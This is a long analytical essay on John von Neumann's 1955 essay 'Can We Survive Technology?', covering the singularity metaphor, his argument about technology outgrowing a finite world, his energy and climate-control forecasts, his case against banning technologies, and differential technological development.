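Many later readers have taken the metaphor from physics instead of mathematics. In *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", as the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records. Brand states in *The Singularity*, a chapter of *The Clock of the Long Now*, that the metaphor "comes from astrophysics". Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* even describes von Neumann as speaking in the 1950s of "a looming event horizon in human history".

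The dates make that last claim very unlikely. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever reach an outside observer. The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined the term in a cosmology paper, *Visual Horizons in World Models* (1956), which the journal received on 23 November 1956, when von Neumann was in hospital with eleven weeks to live. According to *The Formation of Black Holes in General Relativity* (2008), it was David Finkelstein who realised, in 1958, that the surface around a collapsed mass is an event horizon. His paper reached its journal on 9 January 1958, when Ulam's typescript already contained the remark.

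The name "black hole" came later still. Herdeiro and Lemos (2018), in *The black hole fifty years after*, trace it to the physicist Robert Dicke, who around 1960 began comparing collapsed stars to the Black Hole of Calcutta, a notorious prison. It first appeared in print in January 1964, and John Wheeler popularized it from the end of 1967. Roger Penrose proved the first general theorem about singularities in collapsing matter in 1965.

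Physicists already had gravitational singularities before then. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of Einstein's equations seemed to break down at a certain distance from a concentrated mass, and physicists called this distance the "Schwarzschild singularity". As Herdeiro and Lemos explain, Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder showed in 1939 that a collapsing star would pass through it without resistance. The apparent singularity came from the choice of coordinates, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole even though the ground there is normal. *Bridging time across null horizons* (2025) dates the end of the confusion to the 1950s.

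Von Neumann worked at the same institute as Einstein and later Oppenheimer, so he could have had gravity in mind. There is no evidence that he did, and Ulam's words "essential" and "analytic continuation" both point to complex analysis. A comparison with gravity would also have meant something different at the time. Later writers use the black hole as an image of a place that nobody outside can see into, but in the early 1950s the best-known singularity in the theory of gravity was one that physicists were learning to explain away.

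## The crisis described in "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann's essay makes an argument that a reader can check step by step, whereas Ulam's remark has no argument behind it. Von Neumann opens with "the great globe itself", a phrase from *The Tempest*, and claims that the globe is in a "rapidly maturing crisis" because technology has to develop in a world that is "both undersized and underorganized". The earth is too small for what people can now do on it, and its states are too small and too loosely connected. He attributes the crisis to the relation between technology, geography and political organisation, rather than to accidents or human error. He thought it had been plainly visible since the 1940s and traced some phases of it back to 1914.

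### The argument

Von Neumann did not number his premises, but they fall into a fairly clear order:

1. Industrial progress brings more and cheaper energy, easier control of human actions, and faster communication. Each of these makes the other two more effective.
2. Human reaction times and habits fix how long most processes take, so extra speed goes mainly into covering a larger area.
3. Until the early twentieth century, expansion into new territory and larger political units absorbed the tensions that resulted.
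4. The earth is finite, and this room is running out.
5. The techniques that create the dangers are themselves useful, or close relatives of useful ones.
6. The danger is therefore intrinsic to technological power, and further acceleration makes the world less stable.

Von Neumann's claims about speed and territory explain why the crisis came in the mid-twentieth century and not earlier. His claim about useful techniques explains why people could not end it by giving up a few bad inventions, an argument he develops into a case against prohibition.

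The conclusion also rests on the assumption that governments and other institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes. Near the end, von Neumann asks whether people can make the necessary adjustments fast enough, but he leaves the question open and never states the assumption as fact.

The claim about energy, control and communication is the least controversial. Railways burned coal and carried it to other users, and the telegraph let controllers keep track of distant trains. But the list is incomplete. In *The Fabulous Future?*, which looks back at the *Fortune* series before making new forecasts for 2040, Morson and Schapiro (2015) point out that none of the series' contributors imagined the revolution in biology. An engineered germ could do enormous harm without cheap energy or automatic control. Von Neumann could fairly have replied that he was describing what industry had delivered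 so far. Germs also cross borders easily, so adding them to the list would make states look even smaller.

### Reaction times and the reach of weapons

Von Neumann thought that faster machines had not, on the whole, saved time, because most time scales depend on "human reaction times, habits, and other physiological and psychological factors", which machines do not change. A merchant's working day, for example, did not get shorter when goods began to travel by rail. People used the extra speed to run larger operations in the same time, so the political, economic and cultural units that these operations affected also grew.

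A simple calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how this could lead to a crisis. Suppose that a government can manage only what its messages and forces can reach within a day. If they travel at speed v for time t, they reach a distance

r = v × t.

In 24 hours, a traveller covers 240 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour and 2,400 at 100, so a tenfold gain in speed puts about a hundred times as much area within reach. The farthest point on the earth's surface is about 20,000 kilometres away. At 830 kilometres an hour, roughly the cruising speed of a jet bomber in 1955, the whole planet is within a day's reach, and any further gain in speed can only shorten the journey.

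Von Neumann's evidence is mostly military. By 1940, he writes, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Even without nuclear weapons, improvements in aircraft and communications since 1945 might have made Russia too small as well. He expected that any existing country would soon be as vulnerable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been to the weapons of 1900.

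Von Neumann was especially worried that, with nuclear weapons, a minor invention or a feint could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. People had already observed in the First World War that the admiral commanding the British battle fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon", but navies of that period were fairly safe from technical surprises.

This example fits poorly with the claim that human reaction times set the pace, since here technology has made the process itself much shorter. Von Neumann goes further in *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece reprinted soon after the essay in his collected works. He writes that knowing the enemy had only fifty possible tricks, and having an answer to each, would not be enough, because the answer would have to come "almost at the very instant" of the attack.

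I think the claim holds if we read it as describing a period that was ending. While there was still territory to cover, people used extra speed to cover more distance. Once weapons could reach everywhere, extra speed shortened warning times instead, and people did not start thinking faster to compensate. Von Neumann writes only that extending "the area of operations" can no longer absorb further acceleration, without explaining what the acceleration does instead. The obvious answer is that it shortens decision times, which strengthens his case.

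### Automation and computers

Automation is a more general problem for the claim about reaction times, because one machine can regulate another without any human reaction. Von Neumann knew this, and he traces automatic control from the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine to the electronic machines of 1955, which had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and as many as five times that number of crystals. If such machines ran factories, human reactions would no longer determine how long production takes. Industry could use the extra speed to do more in the same place, which would remove some of the pressure to expand.

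In von Neumann's defence, people still decide what the factory should make, train its staff and rewrite the laws that govern it, and these jobs take about as long as they ever did. A faster factory also needs more materials and more customers, many of them in other countries. So automation does not remove the pressure to expand, but it means the link between speed and territory is a historical tendency rather than a law, and holds only as far as people remain part of the process.

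The essay says little else about computers and never uses the word "computer". Von Neumann writes of "machines" that already performed scientific and engineering calculations, large-scale accounting and logistical surveys. He had no doubt that people would also use them to control industrial processes and for "logistical, economic, and other planning". He calls their actions "regulated, preplanned", which implies that a person has done the planning.

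The essay does not mention superhuman intelligence or describe any machine that learns, chooses its own aims or designs a better machine. Von Neumann uses the word "intelligence" once, in the last sentence, for a quality that people will need. He gives several specific examples of harm from nuclear energy and climate control, but none from automation.

Von Neumann knew how fast computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and he knew of one case where it had grown three or four thousandfold since 1946. Perhaps he thought that machines cleverer than people were too remote for an article about the next 25 years, or too strange for a business magazine. "Can We Survive Technology?" is not an early warning about thinking machines, but that doesn't mean he never considered the idea.

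Morson and Schapiro make the opposite mistake when they write that no one in the series, "not even von Neumann", anticipated the information revolution. Von Neumann described progress in the communication of information as explosive and expected automatic control to spread into fields that had never had it, including economic planning. He did not foresee cheap machines in ordinary homes or the networks that connect them. Morson and Schapiro also credit the contributors with correctly guessing that "calculating machines" would be invented, although von Neumann's essay describes such machines as already in use.

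### Room to expand

Von Neumann called the old safety factor "geographical and political Lebensraum". The Nazis had used Lebensraum, German for "living space", to justify conquest in eastern Europe. He almost certainly had this in mind when he chose the word, since he had written to Klari about the rise of Nazism. The word is uncomfortably apt, because industrial countries seldom expanded into empty land, and their expansion often meant conquest, forced labour and the removal of the people who lived there. Expansion did not keep the peace at home either. The Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War both took place while, by his account, the safety factor was still working.

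A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Von Neumann writes that expansion made it possible "to accommodate the major tensions" of technological progress, which need not mean that they were accommodated peacefully. Industrial countries could push much of the harm onto other people while their own industry kept growing. If that is what he meant, the end of expansion is more alarming, because nobody is left outside the system to bear the harm. But this version is hard to test, because if the Napoleonic Wars count as a tension successfully accommodated, it is unclear what would have counted as a failure before 1914.

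West Germany and Japan pose another difficulty. Both lost territory in 1945 and then became richer than they had ever been, so industrial growth evidently does not need new land. A defender of von Neumann could answer that both joined a larger trading and military bloc led by the United States, and that von Neumann counted "ever broader political integration" as part of the safety factor. I find this convincing, but it weakens the next step of the argument. Even when no unclaimed land remains, states can go on combining until only one is left, so the size of the earth, which explains why the world is "undersized", can't explain why it is also "underorganized".

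Von Neumann's claim about the finite earth concerned how far the effects of an action can spread, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about resources. A weapon or a change in the atmosphere can affect the whole planet even when resources are plentiful. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that humanity would soon exhaust its natural resources. As Morson and Schapiro tell the story, Ehrlich picked five metals that he expected to become scarcer, and by 1990 all five had fallen in price. The result seriously embarrassed Ehrlich, but it does not undermine von Neumann, who expected energy to become more abundant and did not predict a shortage of metals.

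Von Neumann does not discuss leaving the earth, which could in principle give people more room. The early attempts to use space were not encouraging, because they extended the area of operations into a region that every country shared. *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?* (Fleming, 2012) describes how an American naval convoy launched three atomic bombs in August and September 1958 and exploded them in near space above the South Atlantic to learn whether such explosions could disrupt an enemy's radio communications and missiles. Both superpowers set off much larger thermonuclear bombs in near space in 1962, and the astronomer Bernard Lovell protested that no government had the right to change the environment significantly without international study and agreement.

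### Energy and "alchemy"

In 1955 the only controlled source of nuclear energy was the fission reactor, which splits heavy nuclei. Von Neumann thought that reactors would soon compete with coal and oil in the United States, and that they could already outcompete them in many countries where fuel cost more. He expected rapid improvement because the technology was only about fifteen years old, and for most of that time engineers had concentrated on making plutonium, not power. He wrote that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would "undoubtedly" make reactors far more economical.

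Von Neumann gave two further reasons why energy might become free rather than just cheap. First, fission is not nature's usual way of releasing nuclear energy, so industry might in the long run turn to "other and still more abundant modes". Second, reactors still made steam to drive a generator, which he compared to building the first cars to look like buggies. Engineers would probably find methods that suited the new source better. He concluded that "a few decades hence energy may be free", like the unmetered air. Coal and oil would then serve mainly as raw materials for chemicals.

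This would not follow even if the physics had worked out. A power station with free fuel still needs builders, repairs and cables, which somebody has to pay for, whereas air needs no delivery. The comparison is more reasonable if the emphasis is on "unmetered", because when nearly all the cost is in the equipment, a supplier might sensibly charge a flat fee instead of measuring how much each customer uses.

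Von Neumann thought the larger change would be the transmutation of elements on an industrial scale, "alchemy rather than chemistry". Nature carries out nuclear processes in stars, and he believed its methods need at least that much space. People would have to do much better than nature, "forced by the limitations of our real estate", and fission had shown that this might be possible. He did not try to predict the results beyond calling them "radical indeed".

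Free energy would be a great benefit, but in the essay it also worsens the crisis. Unlimited energy would probably speed up transport even more, and faster transport was one of the things that had made states too small.

### Climate control

Von Neumann gives more figures for climate control than for any other technology. He explains that the climate depends on the share of the sun's energy that the earth retains, and that small influences seem able to alter that share. His evidence is the carbon dioxide that industry had released by burning coal and oil, and the dust that the volcano Krakatau had thrown into the stratosphere in 1883. More than half of the carbon dioxide had been released within the last generation, and the gas "may have" changed the atmosphere enough to account for a general warming of about one degree Fahrenheit (0.6°C).

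Von Neumann offered the sentence about carbon dioxide as a sign that people could control the climate, though a modern reader is likely to see it as a warning. He was also in the minority in thinking that the gas mattered. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, most experts believed that water vapour already blocked all the radiation that carbon dioxide could absorb. A standard reference work of 1951 described the theory as abandoned. In 1956, a year after the essay, the physicist Gilbert Plass published the calculations that disposed of the water vapour objection. Ellenberg's claim that "back then it wasn't controversial to bring this up" may therefore be right about the politics, but it is wrong about the science. He also states the degree of warming from fossil fuels as a fact, without von Neumann's "may have".

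Von Neumann was right to hedge. In *The early 20th century warming*, Hegerl, Brönnimann and colleagues (2018) report that greenhouse gases and natural influences such as volcanic activity together drove about half of the warming between 1901 and 1950, and that much of the rest was natural variability. AIP attributes the rise up to 1940 mainly to natural causes. On either account, carbon dioxide alone did not produce the whole degree. But he was right about the mechanism, and the warming has since gone far beyond his figure. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average temperature for January to September 2026 about 1.47°C (more than 2.5°F) above the 1850–1900 level.

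Von Neumann estimated that the dust from Krakatau might have lowered the world's temperature by six degrees if it had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years. He gives no unit, but the context implies Fahrenheit, so the drop would be about 3.3°C. The dust actually stayed for about three years, and he reckoned that five such eruptions would probably have had the same effect. He put the last ice age at only fifteen degrees colder than the present, so a six-degree drop would be two-fifths of that difference. He thought another fifteen degrees of warming would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica.

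Measurements from the 1880s allow a rough check of von Neumann's six degrees. Nautilus' *Volcanoes That Made History* says average summer temperatures outside the tropics fell by 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit (0.6°C), mainly because of particles formed from the volcano's sulphur rather than dust. Polvani and Camargo (2020), in *Scant evidence for a volcanically forced winter warming over Eurasia*, note that temperatures did not return to normal until 1888. If five eruptions in a row each added 1.1 degrees of cooling and none of it wore off, the total would be 5.5 degrees, close to von Neumann's figure. But a cooler earth gives off less heat, which slows further cooling, so simple addition probably overestimates the total. McGraw (2024) concludes from simulations that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however massive the eruption. That is less than half von Neumann's estimate, but it applies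 to single eruptions and does not rule out a larger effect from a veil that lasted fifteen years.

He thought people could produce such changes deliberately. A microscopic layer of coloured matter on an ice field, or in the air above it, would melt the ice by reducing the energy it reflects and radiates away. The investment would be on the scale of a railway system. The main difficulty was predicting the results, but he believed science was "rapidly approaching" the necessary knowledge and expected intervention to begin within a few decades. It might even become possible to correct or weaken hurricanes.

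In 1955 von Neumann was as confident as ever that climate control would be possible, but he had become more doubtful about whether anyone should use it. He remarked drily that making a new ice age "in order to annoy others" was not necessarily a rational programme. Fleming writes that he "changed his opinion about climate control" between 1945, when he endorsed a proposal to use computers for influencing the weather, and 1955, when he warned against it. This is true only of his opinion on whether such control should be used.

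Von Neumann was too confident about prediction. In October 1947, as Fleming recounts, an American military project dropped dry ice into an Atlantic hurricane that the scientists expected to weaken and move out to sea. The storm turned west and struck the coast near Savannah, killing one person. The seeding probably did not cause the turn, but the organisers cancelled their press conference and the military classified the records. AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes* describes large field trials in the 1960s that never produced truly convincing results, and the United States sharply cut its weather modification budget between 1972 and 1975.

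Von Neumann's political forecast was better than his technical one. He wrote that climate control would bind countries together more closely than the fear of nuclear war might already have done, because an action in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries. He also foresaw "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". The American military later seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud. According to AIP, the effort failed, and its exposure helped bring about a 1976 international convention against hostile changes to the environment. In 1974 the Soviet climate expert Mikhail Budyko calculated that a few flights a day, burning sulphur in the stratosphere, could counter global warming. His government paid for further research partly because it knew that the ability to cool a region could be used as a weapon.

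### Do usefulness and danger rise together?

Budyko's scheme is a good example of how close von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were, because the same aircraft could protect one country's harvest and ruin another's. Von Neumann writes that the more useful such techniques could be, "the more unstabilizing their effects can also be".

It is doubtful that usefulness and danger rise together as a general rule. Spectacles and anaesthetics have done great good without threatening any country, while nerve gas is extremely dangerous and has hardly any peaceful use. Von Neumann's "can" allows for some exceptions, however, and he was writing about broad powers such as energy and control, not individual products. A broad power is useful because people can apply it to many purposes, and some of those purposes will be harmful. For example, Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about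 science and technology?*, cites an experiment that accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and vaccines against such viruses depend on the same branch of biology.

Nielsen accepts von Neumann's view that the danger is intrinsic, but adds that how dangerous a technology is depends partly on what else exists when it arrives. Intercontinental missiles would have been less of a threat if somebody had first developed an effective shield against them, and a germ that kills one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. On this view, the danger comes partly from the order in which people develop technologies, and a wiser order could reduce it without giving up their benefits.

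The essay is not quite consistent about the source of the danger. Von Neumann writes of technological power that "its danger is intrinsic", but elsewhere he writes that the crisis is inherent in technology's relation to geography and politics. If the relation is the problem, the same technology would be safer in a larger or better organised world, and "intrinsic" is too strong. The passages are compatible if we distinguish the capacity for harm from the crisis. Any great power over nature can do great harm wherever people use it, but whether that capacity threatens everyone depends on how far its effects reach and who controls it.

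The final claim, that further acceleration makes the world less stable, also has a counterexample in nuclear deterrence, since more destructive weapons may have made the two superpowers more careful. Von Neumann saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between them, and he doubted that a real danger would restrain people any better than the apparent dangers of earlier periods had. The following decades support the case for deterrence more than his doubts. But deterrence depends on each side having time to recognise a false alarm, and faster weapons reduce that time, so the world can become less stable even as the superpowers become more careful.

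### The forecasts for 1980

Energy was not free in 1980. Oil prices had risen steeply twice in the previous decade, coal and oil were still the main fuels, and power reactors still drove their generators with steam. Morson and Schapiro call the 1955 forecasts "almost comically off the mark" and quote von Neumann as having foreseen a world in which energy "would be free". Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our fabulous future*, an article about their book, makes the same criticism of the contributors as a group. Von Neumann had written that energy "may be" free "a few decades hence", which need not mean 1980. It was still a poor forecast, but he made it with less certainty than David Sarnoff, the chairman of RCA, who thought it indisputable that cars would run on atomic power.

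Automation spread much as von Neumann expected. No one achieved deliberate control of the climate, and he was wrong to think that scientists would soon be able to predict its effects reliably. He also expected the world to become more complicated when countries beyond the two superpowers had serious weapons. By 1980 France and China had tested nuclear bombs, and India had exploded a nuclear device.

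Von Neumann refused to predict whether there would be a major war before 1980, calling it "presumptuous" to answer firmly. The superpowers did not fight one, which is evidence against the view that war was almost certain but is quite compatible with the danger he described. If the chance of a nuclear war had been one percent every year, the world would still have had a 78 percent chance of getting from 1955 to 1980 without one. At three percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 47 percent.

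## The essay's case against banning technologies, and what it proposed instead

Von Neumann argued that technological power is dangerous in itself. The first remedy he considered was the obvious one, giving up the worst parts of that power, and he called it a "pseudosolution". He argued that a ban on a dangerous technology would fail because of the nature of techniques, the behaviour of states and the habits of industrial civilisation. He did not argue that a ban would be wrong.

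### Lions, lambs and secrets

Von Neumann argues that, in the long run, the parts of technology and their underlying sciences depend on each other so heavily that stopping one would require "a total elimination of all technological progress". In the short run, he writes, helpful and dangerous techniques are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

Von Neumann's evidence is military secrecy, which is meant to keep classified science apart from open science. He thought such a separation lasts "perhaps half a decade", and that a division of any technical field into useful and harmful subjects would probably disappear within ten years.

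Von Neumann had first-hand experience of secrets leaking. In 1946, a year after the first American atomic bomb test in July 1945, he filed a secret patent application for a hydrogen bomb design with the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was passing information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. Even without spies, others can discover the same thing independently. In 1973 a mathematician working for British intelligence found a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. His employers kept it secret, but American academics published an equivalent method in 1977.

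Half a decade is a reasonable estimate for ideas, but it may be too short for skills that depend on a whole industry. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, discusses ASML, a Dutch company with a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guessed that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

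Von Neumann distinguished between secrecy and prohibition. He wrote that a lead of a few years can be valuable in an arms race, but that a separation of harmful from useful technology "would have to be enduring". His case against prohibition relies heavily on this claim, but he gave no argument for it. Even a temporary delay is useful if people make the technology safer during it.

### Enforcing a ban

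Because harmful techniques are close to useful ones and may have military uses, a country that breaks a ban gains an advantage over those that keep it, which von Neumann called "a competitive premium on infringement". Every government would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the others of cheating, so somebody would have to enforce the ban worldwide. But an authority able to do that would need "such scope and perfection" that it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems, so it could not be the means of solving them.

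This argument is neat, but it holds only if countries gain a lot by cheating on a ban. Where they would gain little, they may keep the ban without anyone enforcing it. The argument also assumes that world authority is either complete or absent, although governments can let inspectors into one kind of factory and keep control of everything else.

Von Neumann had seen an attempt of this kind fail. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have learned from the period, treats such episodes as somewhat encouraging, because a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even though most of them fail. If so, an international authority could be created before every other dispute is settled,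 though the record of failures still fits von Neumann's pessimism rather well.

### The ethos of the industrial age

Von Neumann thought his most important objection was that prohibiting invention is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine people accepting a ban only if the disasters they feared had already happened and left them completely disillusioned with technological civilisation. The Second World War had not disillusioned them that much, since the industrial way of life had recovered even in the worst-hit areas, and perhaps there most of all.

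But attitudes can change without a disaster. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes economic models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare, while staying alive is worth as much as ever, so they give up some growth for a better chance of survival. Clancy sees signs of this shift in rich countries, including that a growing share of research spending goes to health and that the cost of complying with major safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

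Public opposition can also work without a formal ban. Nielsen thinks it plausible that opponents of nuclear power stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies with large commercial potential by making them too expensive to develop. Von Neumann could have replied that spending more on safety is very different from renouncing invention. But he had described the ethos "as our age understands it", which allows that a later age might understand it differently.

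### Four attempts at restraint

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It bans purposes instead of techniques, so it doesn't have to separate useful techniques from harmful ones. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a bomb. This means an inspector could not recognise a violation from the microbe alone. The convention also has no inspectors.

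The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Von Neumann had predicted almost exactly this kind of cheating, with peaceful research as cover for military work. Even so, the United States had already renounced its germ weapons, and most members seem to have kept their word. Without the ban, more countries would probably have had such weapons.

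The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is much harder to reconcile with his argument. Its members have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without a world government. They restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer countries to switch. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. But these chemicals had little military value and industry could develop substitutes, so there was little to gain from cheating. There was still some entanglement of benefit and harm, because many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

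The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is a test of the essay's claim about ethos. In July of that year, a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, though no disaster had happened and no law required it. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules, which regulators later relaxed. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The biologists had wanted only enough time to write the rules, and the moratorium gave them that, though von Neumann could have counted it as one more transient success.

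Human cloning became a practical worry after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries outlawed it, and nobody has produced a verified cloned child. The technique continued to develop. In 2013 researchers in Oregon used it to make human embryos as a source of stem cells, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys. Making an embryo for research involves the same procedure as making one for a pregnancy, and many laws therefore ban only implantation. Those bans have held, but few people want to break them and no state would gain much by doing so.

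These measures restricted what people made or did with the underlying knowledge, an approach von Neumann barely considered. None of them suppressed the knowledge itself, and he was right that suppressing it is very hard. His case against bans is strongest for weapons that would give a cheating state a real advantage, and those were the technologies he knew best.

### Differential technological development

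How effective a ban must be depends on how much damage one violation can do. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals, for which imperfect regulation may be enough, with a microscopic robot that could copy itself in the wild, for which "even a single breach could be terminal".

Bostrom agreed with von Neumann that governments probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But they can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons as long as possible. *Differential technology development*,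 a later preprint, tries to turn the idea into a general principle and examines where it is likely to be workable.

Von Neumann's obvious reply would be that someone has to decide in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective, and that means separating the lions from the lambs. Nielsen, who is sympathetic to the proposal, gives several examples of the difficulty. A missile shield looks protective, but it could encourage its owner to strike first by reducing the fear of retaliation. A force that can retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens terrible destruction, but its purpose is to prevent the attack. Some people see deliberate cooling of the earth as a defence against climate change, but Bostrom later warned against forms of it that individuals could use on their own.

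Bostrom's original list of technologies that reduce risk is good evidence for von Neumann's view that useful and harmful technologies are hard to separate. Bostrom recommended the early development of superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, because it could reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people in 2024 would have called such work protective, though he was gradually coming to find it plausible that it might be essential. Bostrom also listed surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

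Estimates differ widely even for a danger that specialists have studied closely. Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half of them experts and half *superforecasters* (people with a proven record in short-term forecasting), debated threats to humanity. By his calculation, the experts' forecasts for new biological dangers imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, faster science is not worth the risk for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' estimates, only someone who puts an enormous value on the distant future would want to slow science down.

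Even rough sorting could be useful, however, because it could remove some dangers while leaving others. Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety as clearly protective, and he thinks vaccines are protective on balance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes a similar view of defensive technologies. It is pessimistic that they will be effective enough in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, but accepts that they may help avoid some risks.

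Clancy also questions whether useful and harmful subjects have to be kept apart permanently. Von Neumann seems to have thought that people could separate them for several years, which might matter a great deal if AI is about to transform society. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, a technology can change from a bad state to a good one as people develop remedies, at a rate that may fall as the technology spreads. Holding back its growth then gives people more time to find remedies.

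A simple example shows what a delay could be worth. If remedies arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of having one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT).

At a rate of 0.1 per year, the average wait is ten years, and the chance that the wait ends during the delay is 39 percent for a five-year delay and 63 percent for a ten-year delay. A separation as long as von Neumann estimated could therefore bring a substantial benefit.

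Von Neumann could still have answered that new technologies keep appearing. Five years may be enough to bring one weapon under control, but not if two more appear in the meantime. Differential development would then need constant revision. Nielsen accepts something close to this, concluding that independent evaluators should regularly reassess which work counts as protective. With that addition, the proposal looks much like what von Neumann recommended.

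### "A long sequence of small, correct decisions"

Von Neumann thought ending war would be a much better solution than banning technologies, but he didn't count on it. He thought the practical arguments against war had never been stronger, but the emotional ones were less stable. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later, and memories of the Second would fade too.

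Even permanent peace between states would not have removed all of the danger. Clancy worries mainly about terrorists who design a virus, and no treaty between governments would bind them. A country that controlled its climate could also harm a neighbour without hostile intent.

Von Neumann could propose only "day-to-day — or perhaps year-to-year — opportunistic measures", which he also described as "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This approach resembles his step-by-step calculations of fluid flow, and small errors can build up in politics as they do in those calculations.

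If safety requires 100 independent decisions and governments get each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that they get all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent it is about 90 percent. Von Neumann's remedy is therefore far too demanding if every decision has to be correct, but much more reasonable if people can notice and repair mistakes. He probably meant the latter, since he promised only "relative" safety and expected "varying amounts of trouble". But he had no answer to Bostrom's case of a technology that allows no recovery from a single mistake.

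The essay ends by naming the qualities people will need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander commented that this sounds like "the smartest man in the world admitting he's not sure what to do", as quoted in a short online post, *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*.

Von Neumann gave no example of a small, correct decision. He wrote that the world would need "new political forms and procedures" but did not describe any. He held back because he thought technology transforms society in ways nobody can predict, and that most early guesses about these changes are wrong. A detailed plan made in 1955 would have rested on such guesses.

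Von Neumann's advice rules out broad prohibitions and the hope that a single treaty or invention would settle the matter. A government that followed it would try to reduce particular risks and keep its ability to change course. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Both steps made the Cold War less dangerous without ending it.

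The hope von Neumann offered is weaker than his advice. He wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through", though he called this only "the most hopeful answer". Any species that can ask whether it will survive has survived so far, so its survival proves little about the next test. He had also just argued that people got through earlier crises partly because they had room to expand, which they were now losing.

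### The Cold War adviser

Von Neumann recommended patience in the essay, but he had not always shown much himself. An obituary in *Life* magazine quoted him as asking, in about 1950, why the United States should bomb the Russians tomorrow and not today. At his Senate confirmation hearing in 1955, he described himself as violently anti-Communist and more militaristic than most people.

Ulam's list of von Neumann's posts includes the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project. When the essay came out, von Neumann was chairing the committee on intercontinental missiles. He was warning *Fortune*'s readers that offensive weapons had surpassed every plausible defence while he helped to build a missile that could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Antikythera's *No Perfect Heroes or Villains* calls his roles in early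 computing and in the nuclear arms race "inseparable".

Von Neumann's military work was at least consistent with his views on prohibition. If nobody can stop a rival from developing a weapon, it makes sense to develop it first. But his work on missiles also gave him a motive to believe that nobody could ban them. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the later treaties than to his confidence.

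A pre-emptive war would have been an attempt to remove the problem all at once, the opposite of a small decision. By 1955 von Neumann had given up that idea, and he wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect a novel cure-all". He may have been thinking of his own former view, though there is no evidence of this.

Oddly, Bostrom's paper partly returns to it. He imagines that most countries agree to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, but one refuses. If persuasion fails, he argues, the others would be justified in using force, even a pre-emptive strike. This would enforce a ban without a world government, but it would require the kind of war that von Neumann had come to reject.

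### The essay in arguments about AI

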